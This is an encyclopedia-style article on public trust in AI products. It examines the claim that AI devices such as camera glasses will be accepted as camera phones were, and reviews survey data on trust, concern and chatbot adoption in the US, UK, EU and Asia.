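# Public trust in AI products and the comparison with the smartphone

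## The argument that AI will be accepted as the smartphone was

The smartphone analogy is the argument that people will come to accept artificial intelligence (AI) products as they came to accept camera phones and smartphones. It comes up most often with AI products that listen or watch, such as voice assistants, doorbell cameras and glasses that film. Companies use it to answer customers and reporters, and some policy analysts use a more general form to argue that lawmakers should hold off on new laws. Opponents reply that earlier fears faded only after the product or the law changed, or that a device that can record all day is not much like a phone.

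Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, made a short version of this argument in June 2026, just after the company showed new models of its glasses, which have a camera and an AI assistant. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Thinks ‘Social Learning’ Can Fix Smart Glasses’ Privacy Problems*, he told reporters he was "old enough to remember when there was controversy about phones having cameras" and said some "social learning" had to happen with the glasses too. He added that the glasses are popular, that people use them successfully, and that Meta tries to make people around the wearer comfortable.

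That was an answer to the press, and Bosworth left most of the argument unsaid. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. When phones first had cameras, many people objected.
2. The objections faded as people used the phones and learned how to behave with them.
3. AI products resemble camera phones in whatever it was that made the objections fade.
4. So the objections to AI products will fade too.

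Hardly anyone disputes that people objected to camera phones, but it is less clear why they stopped. They may have stopped because the harm never came, because the phone was so useful that they put up with it, because schools, gyms and legislatures made rules, or because they gave up. The conclusion follows only if whatever ended the objections happens again with AI, and some of these causes would recur only if somebody worked to bring them about. Gizmodo's writer interpreted Meta's phrase "social learning" as telling the public "it's on you". Meta had not announced a recording light that is harder to disable, a cover for the camera or any change in how it handles users' data.

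### Trust, adoption and acceptance

Trust here means willingness to rely on a product or its maker when it could harm you. Someone can trust a phone's camera to take a good picture but distrust the company that stores the picture and the stranger at the next table who is holding the phone. A survey question about "trust in AI" may likewise measure trust in the product, its maker or the people who use it.

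Adoption, the share of people who own or use a product, is different from trust. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2026 that sales of the company's glasses had tripled within a year (Fortune, 2026). That is good evidence of adoption, but it does not show what the buyers, or the people they look at while wearing the glasses, think of Meta.

Acceptance here means willingness to have a product in use around you, whether or not you use it yourself. The owner of camera glasses chose and paid for them and can take them off, but a bystander, meaning a person recorded by someone else's device, did not choose them and cannot take them off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compares the glasses with phones in its buying advice. EFF points out that a person filming with a phone usually has to pull it out and aim it, whereas reviewers of the glasses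 report that their friends did not notice the camera. Glasses also make it far easier to record continuously, and a bystander who does notice has to walk up to a stranger and object. The Atlantic Council commentary *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law* similarly argues that people cannot consent to surveillance they cannot see, and that smartphones were never this hard to spot.

The sociologist Yann Bruna interviewed people about camera glasses for the European Data Protection Board, the EU body that coordinates privacy regulators. *The connected gaze* (Bruna, 2026) describes a power relation between observer and observed, but adds that people increasingly occupy both positions. This happened with phones. Within some years, nearly everyone who might appear in a stranger's photograph was also carrying a camera, which probably helped acceptance a lot. When only a minority owns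 a product, most bystanders get nothing that offsets the intrusion.

### How products spread, and what people say about them

Sales of a successful product tend to follow an S-shaped curve. The textbook example comes from the sociologists Ryan and Gross, who studied the spread of hybrid seed corn among American farmers. A few farmers tried the new seed while the rest watched. Most of their neighbours switched within a few seasons of seeing the harvest, and the last holdouts followed slowly. According to Saylor Academy, Ryan and Gross found that farmers passed through awareness, interest, evaluation and trial before they adopted the seed. Everett Rogers popularised the general theory in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962).

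The smartphone analogy borrows much from diffusion theory, especially the idea that today's doubters are just later adopters. But the theory's curve counts adopters whether or not they trust the seller. A farmer who plants hybrid corn is counted even if he detests the seed company. The spread of hybrid corn, the theory's best-known case, also involved no bystanders comparable to the people recorded by someone else's device.

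The privacy paradox is the gap between how concerned people say they are about privacy and what they do to protect it. For example, a shopper may tell a pollster that supermarkets know too much, then use a loyalty card to save on groceries. The shopper may care more about the discount than about privacy, may not know what the supermarket does with the data, or may have little choice because every shop nearby runs the same scheme. Sales figures alone cannot show which explanation is right, because the shopper does the same thing in each case.

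A third idea, contextual integrity, helps explain the worry. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed that privacy depends on the norms of the setting in which information is gathered and passed on. Under this theory, sharing information can violate privacy even when the information isn't secret. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor, who may describe a patient's symptoms to a colleague to get help with a diagnosis but should leave out the name. Describing the same symptoms to the patient's employer would clearly be a breach.

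*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, explains how contextual integrity is applied. Any flow of information is described by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the rule under which it moves. To judge a new technology, one first finds an older setting that resembles it and compares the flows. If the new flow breaks the old rule, it is suspect, and one then asks whether it serves the purposes of the setting, or wider moral and political values, well enough to be justified. Nissenbaum and others compared search engines with public libraries. A library that passed a reader's borrowing record to outsiders would break its own norms, so a search company that shares search histories needs a good reason.

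On this view, the question to ask about a camera is where the picture goes, rather than whether people are still upset. A snapshot of a dinner that a friend keeps on their phone fits the norms of a dinner. If a device sends the same scene to its maker's servers, the recipient has changed, and pointing out that phones also have cameras does not address that change.

Diamantis, however, criticizes the theory of contextual integrity. He argues that data practices that survive a challenge in court become part of the social background, which leaves few ways to object to them under the theory because it uses that background as its standard. He is writing about judges, but the same could happen with the public, since people who expect to be on camera everywhere will report less alarm at another camera. A survey that shows concern falling is not enough to tell whether people are at ease or have stopped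 expecting anything better.

### The privacy panic cycle

The most developed general version of the argument is *The Privacy Panic Cycle*, a 2015 report by Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington. ITIF's summary presents the cycle as a companion to the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle". Castro and McQuinn think people see through marketing hype but are less sceptical of claims of harm.

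ITIF's *New Report Illustrates How Overheated Rhetoric Creates a ‘Privacy Panic Cycle’* (2015) divides the cycle into four stages, with turning points between them. In "Trusting Beginnings" few people have the technology and few worry about it. At the "Point of Panic" privacy advocates raise the alarm. The media and politicians spread it during "Rising Panic", until it reaches the "Height of Hysteria". In "Deflating Fears" people use the technology, see its benefits and calm down, until they reach the "Point of Practicality". In "Moving On" the great majority no longer believe the advocates. Names such as "Height of Hysteria" imply that the fears are unreasonable.

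Castro and McQuinn based the pattern on three historical cases: the portable Kodak camera of 1888, the transistor in the mid-twentieth century, and radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, small chips that identify an object by radio, in the early 2000s. They listed drones, Google's camera glasses and search engines among the panics then still under way. RFID is a fair example of the pattern. Frith's *Radio-Frequency Identification* recounts that in the mid-2000s consumer and privacy groups around the world called boycotts over it, and some evangelical Christians took it for a sign of the Antichrist. RFID is now used in toll lanes, contactless subway cards and supply chains, and many people have never heard of it. At the report's launch, Castro charted the number of articles on RFID and privacy from 2000 to 2015 (*The Sky is Not Falling*, 2015), but this measures press coverage rather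 than public opinion.

ITIF did better the next year by using opinion data. The Pew Research Center had asked Americans about six imaginary bargains in which they would give up personal information for some benefit. Respondents were readiest to accept the familiar ones, such as workplace cameras, and least ready to accept smart thermostats, insurers' monitoring of cars and an invented social network. In ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* (2016), the think tank predicted that concern about the newer technologies would fall if Pew asked again in a few years. It also compared Pew's answers with older polls:

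| Technology | Earlier poll | Pew's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace cameras against theft | 2005: 15% agreed with them, 43% disagreed | 54% found them acceptable, 24% did not |
| Supermarket loyalty cards | 2004: 52% worried about how much information supermarkets collected | 32% found the exchange for savings unacceptable |

The camera figures are striking, but ITIF conceded that the methods differed, and that difference invalidates the loyalty card comparison. A shopper can worry about data collection and still accept a discount, so a single survey on a single day could have produced both loyalty card figures.

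Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro applied the argument to AI in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published in May 2023 by the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF. They placed generative AI in the "Rising Panic" stage and asked policymakers to put laws aimed directly at it on hold until the fear subsided. More than three years have now passed, long enough to see whether concern has risen or fallen. ITIF's *Smart Glasses Have Arrived* (2021) had made the same case for camera glasses, which people might find "creepy" at first. ITIF considered rules for particular devices premature and wanted a federal privacy law covering all technologies instead.

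ITIF receives money from companies whose products it defends. Its current list of donors, *Our Supporters*, covers those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. It includes Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Samsung and the AI company Anthropic, along with foundations and firms in unrelated industries. The list does not show who gave in 2015. Funding from these companies is a reason to look closely at how the think tank chose its cases, though it does not make the argument wrong.

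### Replies to the cycle

Adam Thierer, who was sympathetic to the thesis, made one of the more useful criticisms of it. He was then a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, had written at length about "technopanics", and spoke at the report's launch. In the Technology Liberation Front's *New ITIF Study on “Privacy Panics”* (2015), he praised the report but complained that it avoids the question of which privacy harm would be serious enough to panic about. He wrote that some harm surely must be serious enough, and that he too had not done enough to specify it. He also thought Castro and McQuinn were wrong to treat privacy professionals as people with an interest in inflating fears, since many of them spend their working days calming those fears. Without a definition of serious harm, the claim that "the fears never materialised" is hard to check, because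 one can always describe what did happen as milder than what people feared.

In *Panic in Privacy City* (2015), Tim Henwood of the New Zealand privacy commissioner's office argued that the alarm itself helps reduce the danger. Warnings go into companies' risk registers, shape laws and manners, and show designers what to avoid. Castro and McQuinn observe that fear gives way to calm and infer that the fear was groundless. In Henwood's account, calm also follows fear, but it would not have come if everyone had kept quiet. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) gives a similar history, in which public alarm over a new technology has tended to bring demands for government to step in.

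One of Grady and Castro's examples fits Henwood's argument fairly well. In 1942 the American musicians' union banned its members from recording because it feared that records would put them out of work. In one poll, 73 percent of respondents wanted legal action against the union. After a Senate committee hearing, the union agreed to phase out the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro write that the fears subsided from then on, and they are right that recordings did not end live music. But the musicians calmed down after they got paid, so familiarity with the gramophone cannot be the whole explanation.

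The choice of cases is also a problem. The Kodak, the transistor and RFID all survived. A study that looks only at technologies in everyday use will find that fear of them faded, because technologies that people rejected out of fear are not in everyday use. Rogers discussed a related fault in his own field, which he called its pro-innovation bias. A fair test would follow every product that alarmed people at its launch, including those that failed.

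Google Glass, the camera glasses that Google brought out in the early 2010s, would be on that list. ITIF's summary cites it as an example of the harm caused by panic. Seven in ten consumers said they would not use it because of privacy concerns, and Google discontinued it. Castro, however, told the launch audience that poll numbers should not drive policy, and showed a slide quoting a survey in which 87 percent of consumers were concerned about the data that smart devices collect. These positions are difficult to reconcile, because if stated concern helped to cause Glass's failure, then it sometimes does predict what people will do. A defender can answer that camera glasses came back a decade later and that the cycle had only paused. That may be true, but the cycle has no set length, and if a discontinued product can be counted as one whose fears have not yet subsided, no failure could be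 evidence against the theory.

### Convenience without trust

Another defence is that AI products don't need trust to sell. At the CES electronics show in Las Vegas in January 2026, Samsung hosted a panel on trust in AI, where most speakers said that companies must earn it through security and openness. Amy Webb, who runs the forecasting firm Future Today Strategy Group, disagreed. "They don't buy things because of trust. They buy things because of convenience", she said of consumers, according to Samsung (2026). Just before that, she had said more cautiously that people do not decide on trust alone. That is almost a truism, but the stronger claim is interesting because it would mean that AI products will sell however much people distrust AI.

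For a company, Webb's point that people buy for convenience is as good as the smartphone analogy, maybe better, but it gives the analogy little support. If people buy for convenience, a rise in sales doesn't show whether their distrust has faded, and Bosworth's remark that the glasses are popular isn't evidence that anyone has got used to them. Webb's point also covers only buyers, and a bystander in a café gets none of the convenience.

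### Three predictions

The smartphone analogy makes three predictions that the history of particular products can test.

If AI is accepted as the smartphone was, concern should fall as use spreads. Testing this prediction requires asking comparable people the same question at several dates and comparing their answers with figures for use. The prediction fails if concern holds steady or rises as use grows. If concern falls only among users, the prediction holds for adoption but not for acceptance.

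According to this argument, concern about a product does not keep people from buying it. If so, sales should depend little on how worried people say they are, and a privacy scandal should barely reduce them. The best tests are products that people can easily do without, because owning a smartphone shows very little about the effect of concern when the owner needs one for a job or a bank account.

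Norms, law and design settle the worries that remain. Bosworth, ITIF and Henwood could all agree with this, but they would mean different things by it. Bosworth thinks the public does most of the learning, ITIF would add a general privacy law, and Henwood expects makers and legislators to act because people complained. The order of events can help show which account fits a given case. If the worry subsided before the maker or the law changed anything, the case supports Bosworth's version of the analogy. If the change came first, familiarity may have had little to do with easing the worry.

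## What surveys find about trust in AI

In the United States, about half of adults are more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in 2023, even though chatbot use rose from a third of adults in 2024 to about half in early 2026. People in parts of Asia are much more hopeful. Most of these surveys are about AI in general, though, and few measure people's willingness to rely on a product.

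### American concern since 2021

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table gives results from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) for all adults and two age groups.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
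|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release. The Pew Research Center worded the question differently in 2021, giving a short definition first and asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs", according to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The change in wording cannot explain the jump, because Pew was already using the present wording in 2022. Since 2023 the total has stayed between 50 and 52 percent, which is no real change given the 1.8-point margin of error in June 2026.

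The overall level of concern stayed flat, but age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 to 47 percent, dropping in each survey. The margins of error are wider for single age groups than for the whole sample, but the same trend across four surveys is probably more than noise. Concern in the older group has therefore risen, peaked and declined, as the smartphone analogy predicts. However, only 8 percent of this group are more excited than concerned, about the same as in 2023, so most of those who are no longer mainly concerned now feel equally concerned and excited.

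Jobs may account for some of the difference. In 2024 and 2026 Pew also asked whether AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The age groups in which that expectation grew most are also those in which concern grew most:

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
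| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |

Results from four age groups are weak evidence about causes, and a growing dislike of AI in general could have changed both answers. But if fear for jobs is driving concern, the comparison with camera phones is weaker. People who worried about cameras in phones could learn over a few years that strangers rarely photographed them. Using a chatbot every day does not reassure people that employers will keep hiring, and it may make them more worried.

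Pew put the June 2026 question to 3,488 members of its American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults who answer its surveys. It recruits members by drawing home addresses at random, so people cannot volunteer. Most answer online and some by telephone. When the panel was online only, Pew gave tablets and data plans to members who had no internet at home. Including people without home internet matters in a survey about technology, because a sample of keen internet users would probably view technology too favorably.

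The question measures the balance between two feelings but not their strength, so a person whose mild worry turns into dread gives the same answer as before. It does not mention any product or company, or ask whether the respondent would rely on one. People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". In a British study of particular uses, NatCen, a social research institute, found that 93 percent of adults had heard of driverless cars and 90 percent of facial recognition in policing, but only 18 percent of AI in welfare assessments. Answers about "AI in daily life" partly reflect whichever uses have been in the news.

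### Companies, government and personal data

In February 2026, Pew surveyed 5,119 people from the same panel. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 40 percent expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 percent expect a positive one. People are less pessimistic about the effect on themselves, with 31 percent expecting it to be negative and 23 percent positive. Sixty-three percent think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly.

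Seventy-one percent of respondents expect the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3 percent expect it to make that information more secure. This is the finding most relevant to devices that listen or watch. Respondents might have been thinking of hackers, advertisers or the AI company itself, so the result does not show whom they distrust.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 59 percent of respondents in 2026 had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62 to 67 percent. The figure for companies held steady because changes in the two parties offset each other. Among Republicans, the share with little or no confidence in companies fell from 60 to 53 percent, while among Democrats it rose from 59 to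 65 percent. Each party's views of the government shifted in the same direction as its views of companies, but by more. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, which is a more likely explanation for these shifts than the products themselves, since members of both parties use the same ones.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports the same reversal in another survey, the National AI Opinion Monitor. From late 2024 to the summer of 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI acts in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 percent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. Overall confidence stayed at 46 percent, even as the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 percent. The Rutgers researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but their 5,154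 respondents came from a non-random online sample, so their percentages are less reliable than Pew's. Pew found the same partisan swap in a random sample, however. A rise in confidence can therefore be a side effect of an election, and a survey of only the party pleased with the result would look like evidence that the public was getting used to AI.

The results of another yearly survey, run by Gallup and Bentley University, at first fit the smartphone analogy. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved for two years, then slipped from 31 to 27 percent, though it remains above the levels of 2023 and 2024. A defender of the analogy can fairly call this a bad year in a longer recovery.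 Among adults under 30, however, the share who trust businesses at least somewhat fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent.

Pollsters who ask directly about trust also find little of it. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that 36 percent of Americans do not trust AI at all, up nine points from the previous August, and another 27 percent trust it only a little. Of the institutions and uses listed, only people's personal use of AI earned more trust than distrust. That fits the distinction between trust in a product and trust in whoever else has it.

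In a March 2026 poll, 76 percent of Americans said they can trust information generated by AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 21 percent said most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These results were about the same as in April 2025, although many more people had used AI for research by the time of the 2026 poll. The 76 percent includes 49 percent who chose "only some of the time", which is a reasonable answer for a careful chatbot user and not necessarily a hostile one.

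### How wording and sampling change the answer

Two of these surveys asked Americans in 2026 whether AI does more harm or more good, and got very different answers. Gallup and Bentley let people choose "equal amounts" of both, while Quinnipiac let them choose only more harm or more good.

| Survey | More harm than good | More good than harm | Equal amounts | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup | 39% | 9% | 52% | not reported |
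| Quinnipiac | 55% | 34% | not offered | 11% |

Suppose the two pollsters had surveyed people with the same views, and their questions differed only in whether they offered a middle answer. Without that answer, the 52 percent who chose it would have split three ways, with 25 points going to "more good", 16 to "more harm" and 11 to no opinion. On these assumptions, about half of the people in the middle lean towards good when pressed, and just under a third lean towards harm. A newspaper could report from one survey that only one American in eleven thinks AI does more good than harm, and from the other that one in three does.

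The assumption is too simple because Gallup asked about society in general, while Quinnipiac asked about people's own day-to-day lives. The Pew figures show that people are more hopeful about themselves than about society. Quinnipiac also used live telephone interviewers. The calculation therefore gives only a rough idea of how much a middle option can affect the results. Comparing each pollster's results with its own earlier ones is safer. The share answering "more harm" rose by 11 points in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026, and by 8 points in Gallup's between 2025 and 2026. Responses to Pew's question about concern changed by only 2 points over roughly the same period.

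The choice of sample can mislead just as much. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, reported for Euronews that a majority of 1,088 respondents distrusted each of nine leaders of the AI industry. Distrust ranged from 65 percent for Satya Nadella of Microsoft to 81 percent for Alex Karp of the data analysis company Palantir. The poll, by the broadcaster CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab, covered only people aged 18 to 34, as Gizmodo noted. Lahiri leaves out the age limit and places the result next to Pew's figures for all adults, so a reader would take it for the opinion of the whole country. In Gallup's survey, trust in business fell most among people under 30.

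A second weakness of that poll is that its results include nobody without an opinion. TechSpot reports that 35 percent trusted Nadella, and the other 65 percent did not. Some respondents must have known little about him, and without a "don't know" answer, the poll probably counted many of them as distrustful.

### Britain and the European Union

British opinion looks much like American opinion. In December 2025, YouGov found that 18 percent of UK adults trust AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72 percent would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. These questions come closer than Pew's to measuring whether people would rely on AI, and correspondingly fewer people expressed trust than general attitudes might suggest. No business sector had more people trusting its use of AI than distrusting it.

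YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about the technology's risks. Around the beginning of October, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale's (2026) *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that three in five are not fans. Tobacco and gambling firms have long sold to people who think badly of them, and AI firms seem to be doing something similar. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of the public uses AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

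Some of that use is reluctant and reflects resignation more than approval. In an April survey by King's College London (2026), 48 percent of 2,000 respondents said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, yet 43 percent agreed that they will use AI in the future and 26 percent disagreed. A second King's College London survey, in June, found that 42 percent deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of privacy and security concerns, and that 70 percent think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

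The June survey also found that 52 percent of UK adults think AI has more risks than benefits, up from 48 percent in October 2023. When Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2026), asked about particular harms, 81 percent mentioned difficulty in telling whether news is fake, and 77 percent mentioned the use of personal data without consent.

The European Union as a whole is more hopeful. Lahiri cites a survey by the firm Verian for the European Commission in which 55 percent of EU citizens expected AI to affect daily life positively over the next 20 years and 35 percent negatively. That leaves only 10 percent for all other responses, so Quinnipiac's question, which also had no middle option, is the better American comparison. In that survey, 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives and 55 percent expected more harm than good. The questions differ in other ways,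 but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

However, 66 percent of respondents in the same Verian survey thought AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, and 84 percent wanted careful management of AI and robots. Euronews also reported in *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) that most Europeans do not trust large technology companies with their data. EU citizens can therefore expect AI to improve their daily lives but not want to give companies recordings of them.

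### Why people worry less in some countries

The pollster Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries about AI in the spring of 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, collects the results with those of other international surveys. Across the countries, 59 percent agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 percent in 2024, and 52 percent said that such products make them nervous, up from 50 percent. Ipsos asks about the two separately, so both can rise at once, and apparently many people agree with both.

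Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain. These are some of the warier countries, and the increases are the best support for the smartphone analogy in any general survey. The figures stop in early 2025, though, and Americans' answers to questions about harm from AI became more negative after that.

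People in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were more often excited than nervous. In North America and Europe, excitement was generally lower and nervousness higher. Another 2025 survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered 48,340 people in 47 countries and found a similar divide among employees. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80 percent said they regularly use AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half said so, and between 40 and 48 percent trusted it.

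Online surveys in poorer countries may reach people who don't represent the wider population, which could explain the differences in trust between countries. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents to the Melbourne survey were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The Melbourne researchers tested part of this explanation by comparing people of similar age and education across countries. The differences remained, which suggests that the gap is not merely between young graduates and everyone else.

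I don't think the test settles the matter, because people who answer online surveys may differ from their neighbours in other ways. The AI Index itself contains a hint of this. Employees in emerging economies reported the most AI use, whereas data on whole populations show that AI use rises strongly with national income per head. The respondents in poorer countries were therefore probably far more exposed to AI than most of their compatriots, and controlling for age and education removes only some of that difference.

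Another possible explanation is that people in some countries agree more readily with any statement a pollster reads out, but this cannot fully explain the results. Such a habit would raise agreement with both "makes me nervous" and "makes me excited", yet China and Indonesia had the highest excitement of all and nervousness below 50 percent.

Other explanations fit the pattern, but these surveys have not tested them:

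- Expectations about jobs differ. More than 60 percent of respondents in India, Nigeria, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, while 67 percent in the United States and 68 percent in Canada expected it to eliminate them. Japan and South Korea were on the hopeful side too, so national wealth does not decide the matter.
- People may worry less where they trust the state to step in. Eighty-one percent of Singaporeans and 76 percent of Indonesians trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. In the United States 31 percent did, the lowest share of any country in the survey.
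- Employers may make a difference. About 85 to 90 percent of Indian respondents said their organisation supports AI strategy, training and responsible use.

These are all poll answers, and generally hopeful people tend to give hopeful answers to every question. Showing that trust in government makes people less worried about AI would take more evidence, such as a survey of the same people before and after a government passed a strict law.

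Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries measured trust in AI regulators more than trust in AI products. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. If confidence in regulators helps people accept a technology, American companies selling AI devices abroad may start with a disadvantage that Japanese makers of camera phones did not have.

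A hopeful public may not stay hopeful. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who were nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points, more than in any other country Ipsos surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by 2 points. Indian employees were already among the heaviest users of AI at work.

### Whether knowledge brings trust

Dellinger (2026), in *Survey Finds Americans See AI as Comparable to Humans*, argues that the Bentley-Gallup results suggest the opposite of what companies and governments often assume, which is that people distrust AI because they do not know it well. The share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026, while attitudes toward AI got worse. But these are national averages, so the people who learned more about AI may not be the ones who turned against it.

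Quinnipiac's poll allows a better comparison, because it breaks down the answers by how much respondents say they know about AI:

| Say they know about AI | A great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 25% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Expect more harm than good in their daily lives | 54% | 53% | 55% | 61% |
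| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Think the people leading AI development do not represent their interests | 64% | 55% | 43% | 29% |

People who say they know more about AI trust the product somewhat more and its makers much less. They are also more likely to be very concerned. Their lower trust in the makers is partly because they are more likely to have an opinion. Of those who say they know hardly anything, 69 percent said they did not know enough to judge whether AI's leaders represent them, against 27 percent of those who say they know a great deal. Still, the opinions people do form are mostly unfavourable, and only 9 percent of the group who say they know most thought these leaders represent their interests. A campaign to teach the public about AI could therefore make people more willing to use a chatbot and more suspicious of the company behind it.

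People are poor judges of what they know. The Rutgers researchers gave respondents 12 statements about AI and asked whether each was accurate. The average score was 48 percent, about what random guessing would produce. Daily users scored 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics. So the Quinnipiac table compares people who feel informed with people who do not. Daily users were also only slightly less likely to describe themselves as worried, at 48 percent compared with half of all adults.

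In Britain, by contrast, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, found with Ipsos that trust in AI and optimism about it are closely linked to regular use, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. The Tony Blair Institute wants wider adoption, and 38 percent of respondents cited lack of trust as a barrier to it. The link could arise because using AI builds trust, or because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. Surveys that question different people each year cannot separate these explanations. That would require following the same people as they start using AI, or giving some of them access at random.

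Young adults use AI more than older adults do but expect worse from it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that use builds trust. In February 2026, 48 percent of Americans under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 percent of those aged 50 and over, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Young adults might be even more negative if they used AI less. They may also have more to lose, because they are looking for their first jobs.

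AI researchers, who know the most about AI, are far more hopeful about it than the public. In a 2024 Pew survey that Stanford HAI summarises, 73 percent of AI experts in the United States expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of adults. Pew defined experts as authors and presenters at AI conferences. These people chose the field, and many earn their living from it, so they may have been optimistic before they became experts. However, the experts were about as pessimistic as the public about elections.

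## AI chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer requests in ordinary language, have spread through the United States much faster than the personal computer did and about as fast as the internet, or faster. Most users worry about what happens to their conversations, but few do much about it. Studying chatbots is a good way to learn how trust relates to adoption, but it reveals little about acceptance, because a chatbot mostly collects what its own user types and has few bystanders.

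### How many people use them

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. About half of those users, 24 percent of all adults, used one every day. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 44 percent of adults, up from 18 percent in 2023. Google's Gemini was second at 24 percent.

In 2024 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, but in 2026 it asked whether people ever use them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would say yes to the first question but should say no to the second, so the new wording probably hides some of the growth.

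Some adults rely on chatbots in situations where a bad answer can do harm. Twenty percent use them for medical advice and 10 percent for emotional support. The most common use is searching for information, at 42 percent. Sixty percent of adults also read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, which don't require opening a chatbot or signing up.

The number of users worldwide has grown even faster. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects press reports that ChatGPT had 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million in December 2024 and 500 million in April 2025. In June 2026, the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) cited an estimate by the internet statistics publisher DataReportal that more than a billion people use standalone AI tools of all kinds each month.

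### Comparing AI with the PC and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares AI with older technologies by reusing an old survey question. In 1984, the US government's Current Population Survey began asking workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. In August and November 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming asked more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 nearly the same question about generative AI, and asked separately about use outside work. They defined generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, so they counted users of image generators as well as chatbots.

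Their respondents came from a panel of about 15 million volunteers run by the survey company Qualtrics. Participants get between $1.65 and $2.75 for a survey of about ten minutes, according to slides by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI + Generative AI in the Labor Market*. The economists weighted the answers to match the government survey on education, employment, occupation and other characteristics. But weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as a liking for new technology.

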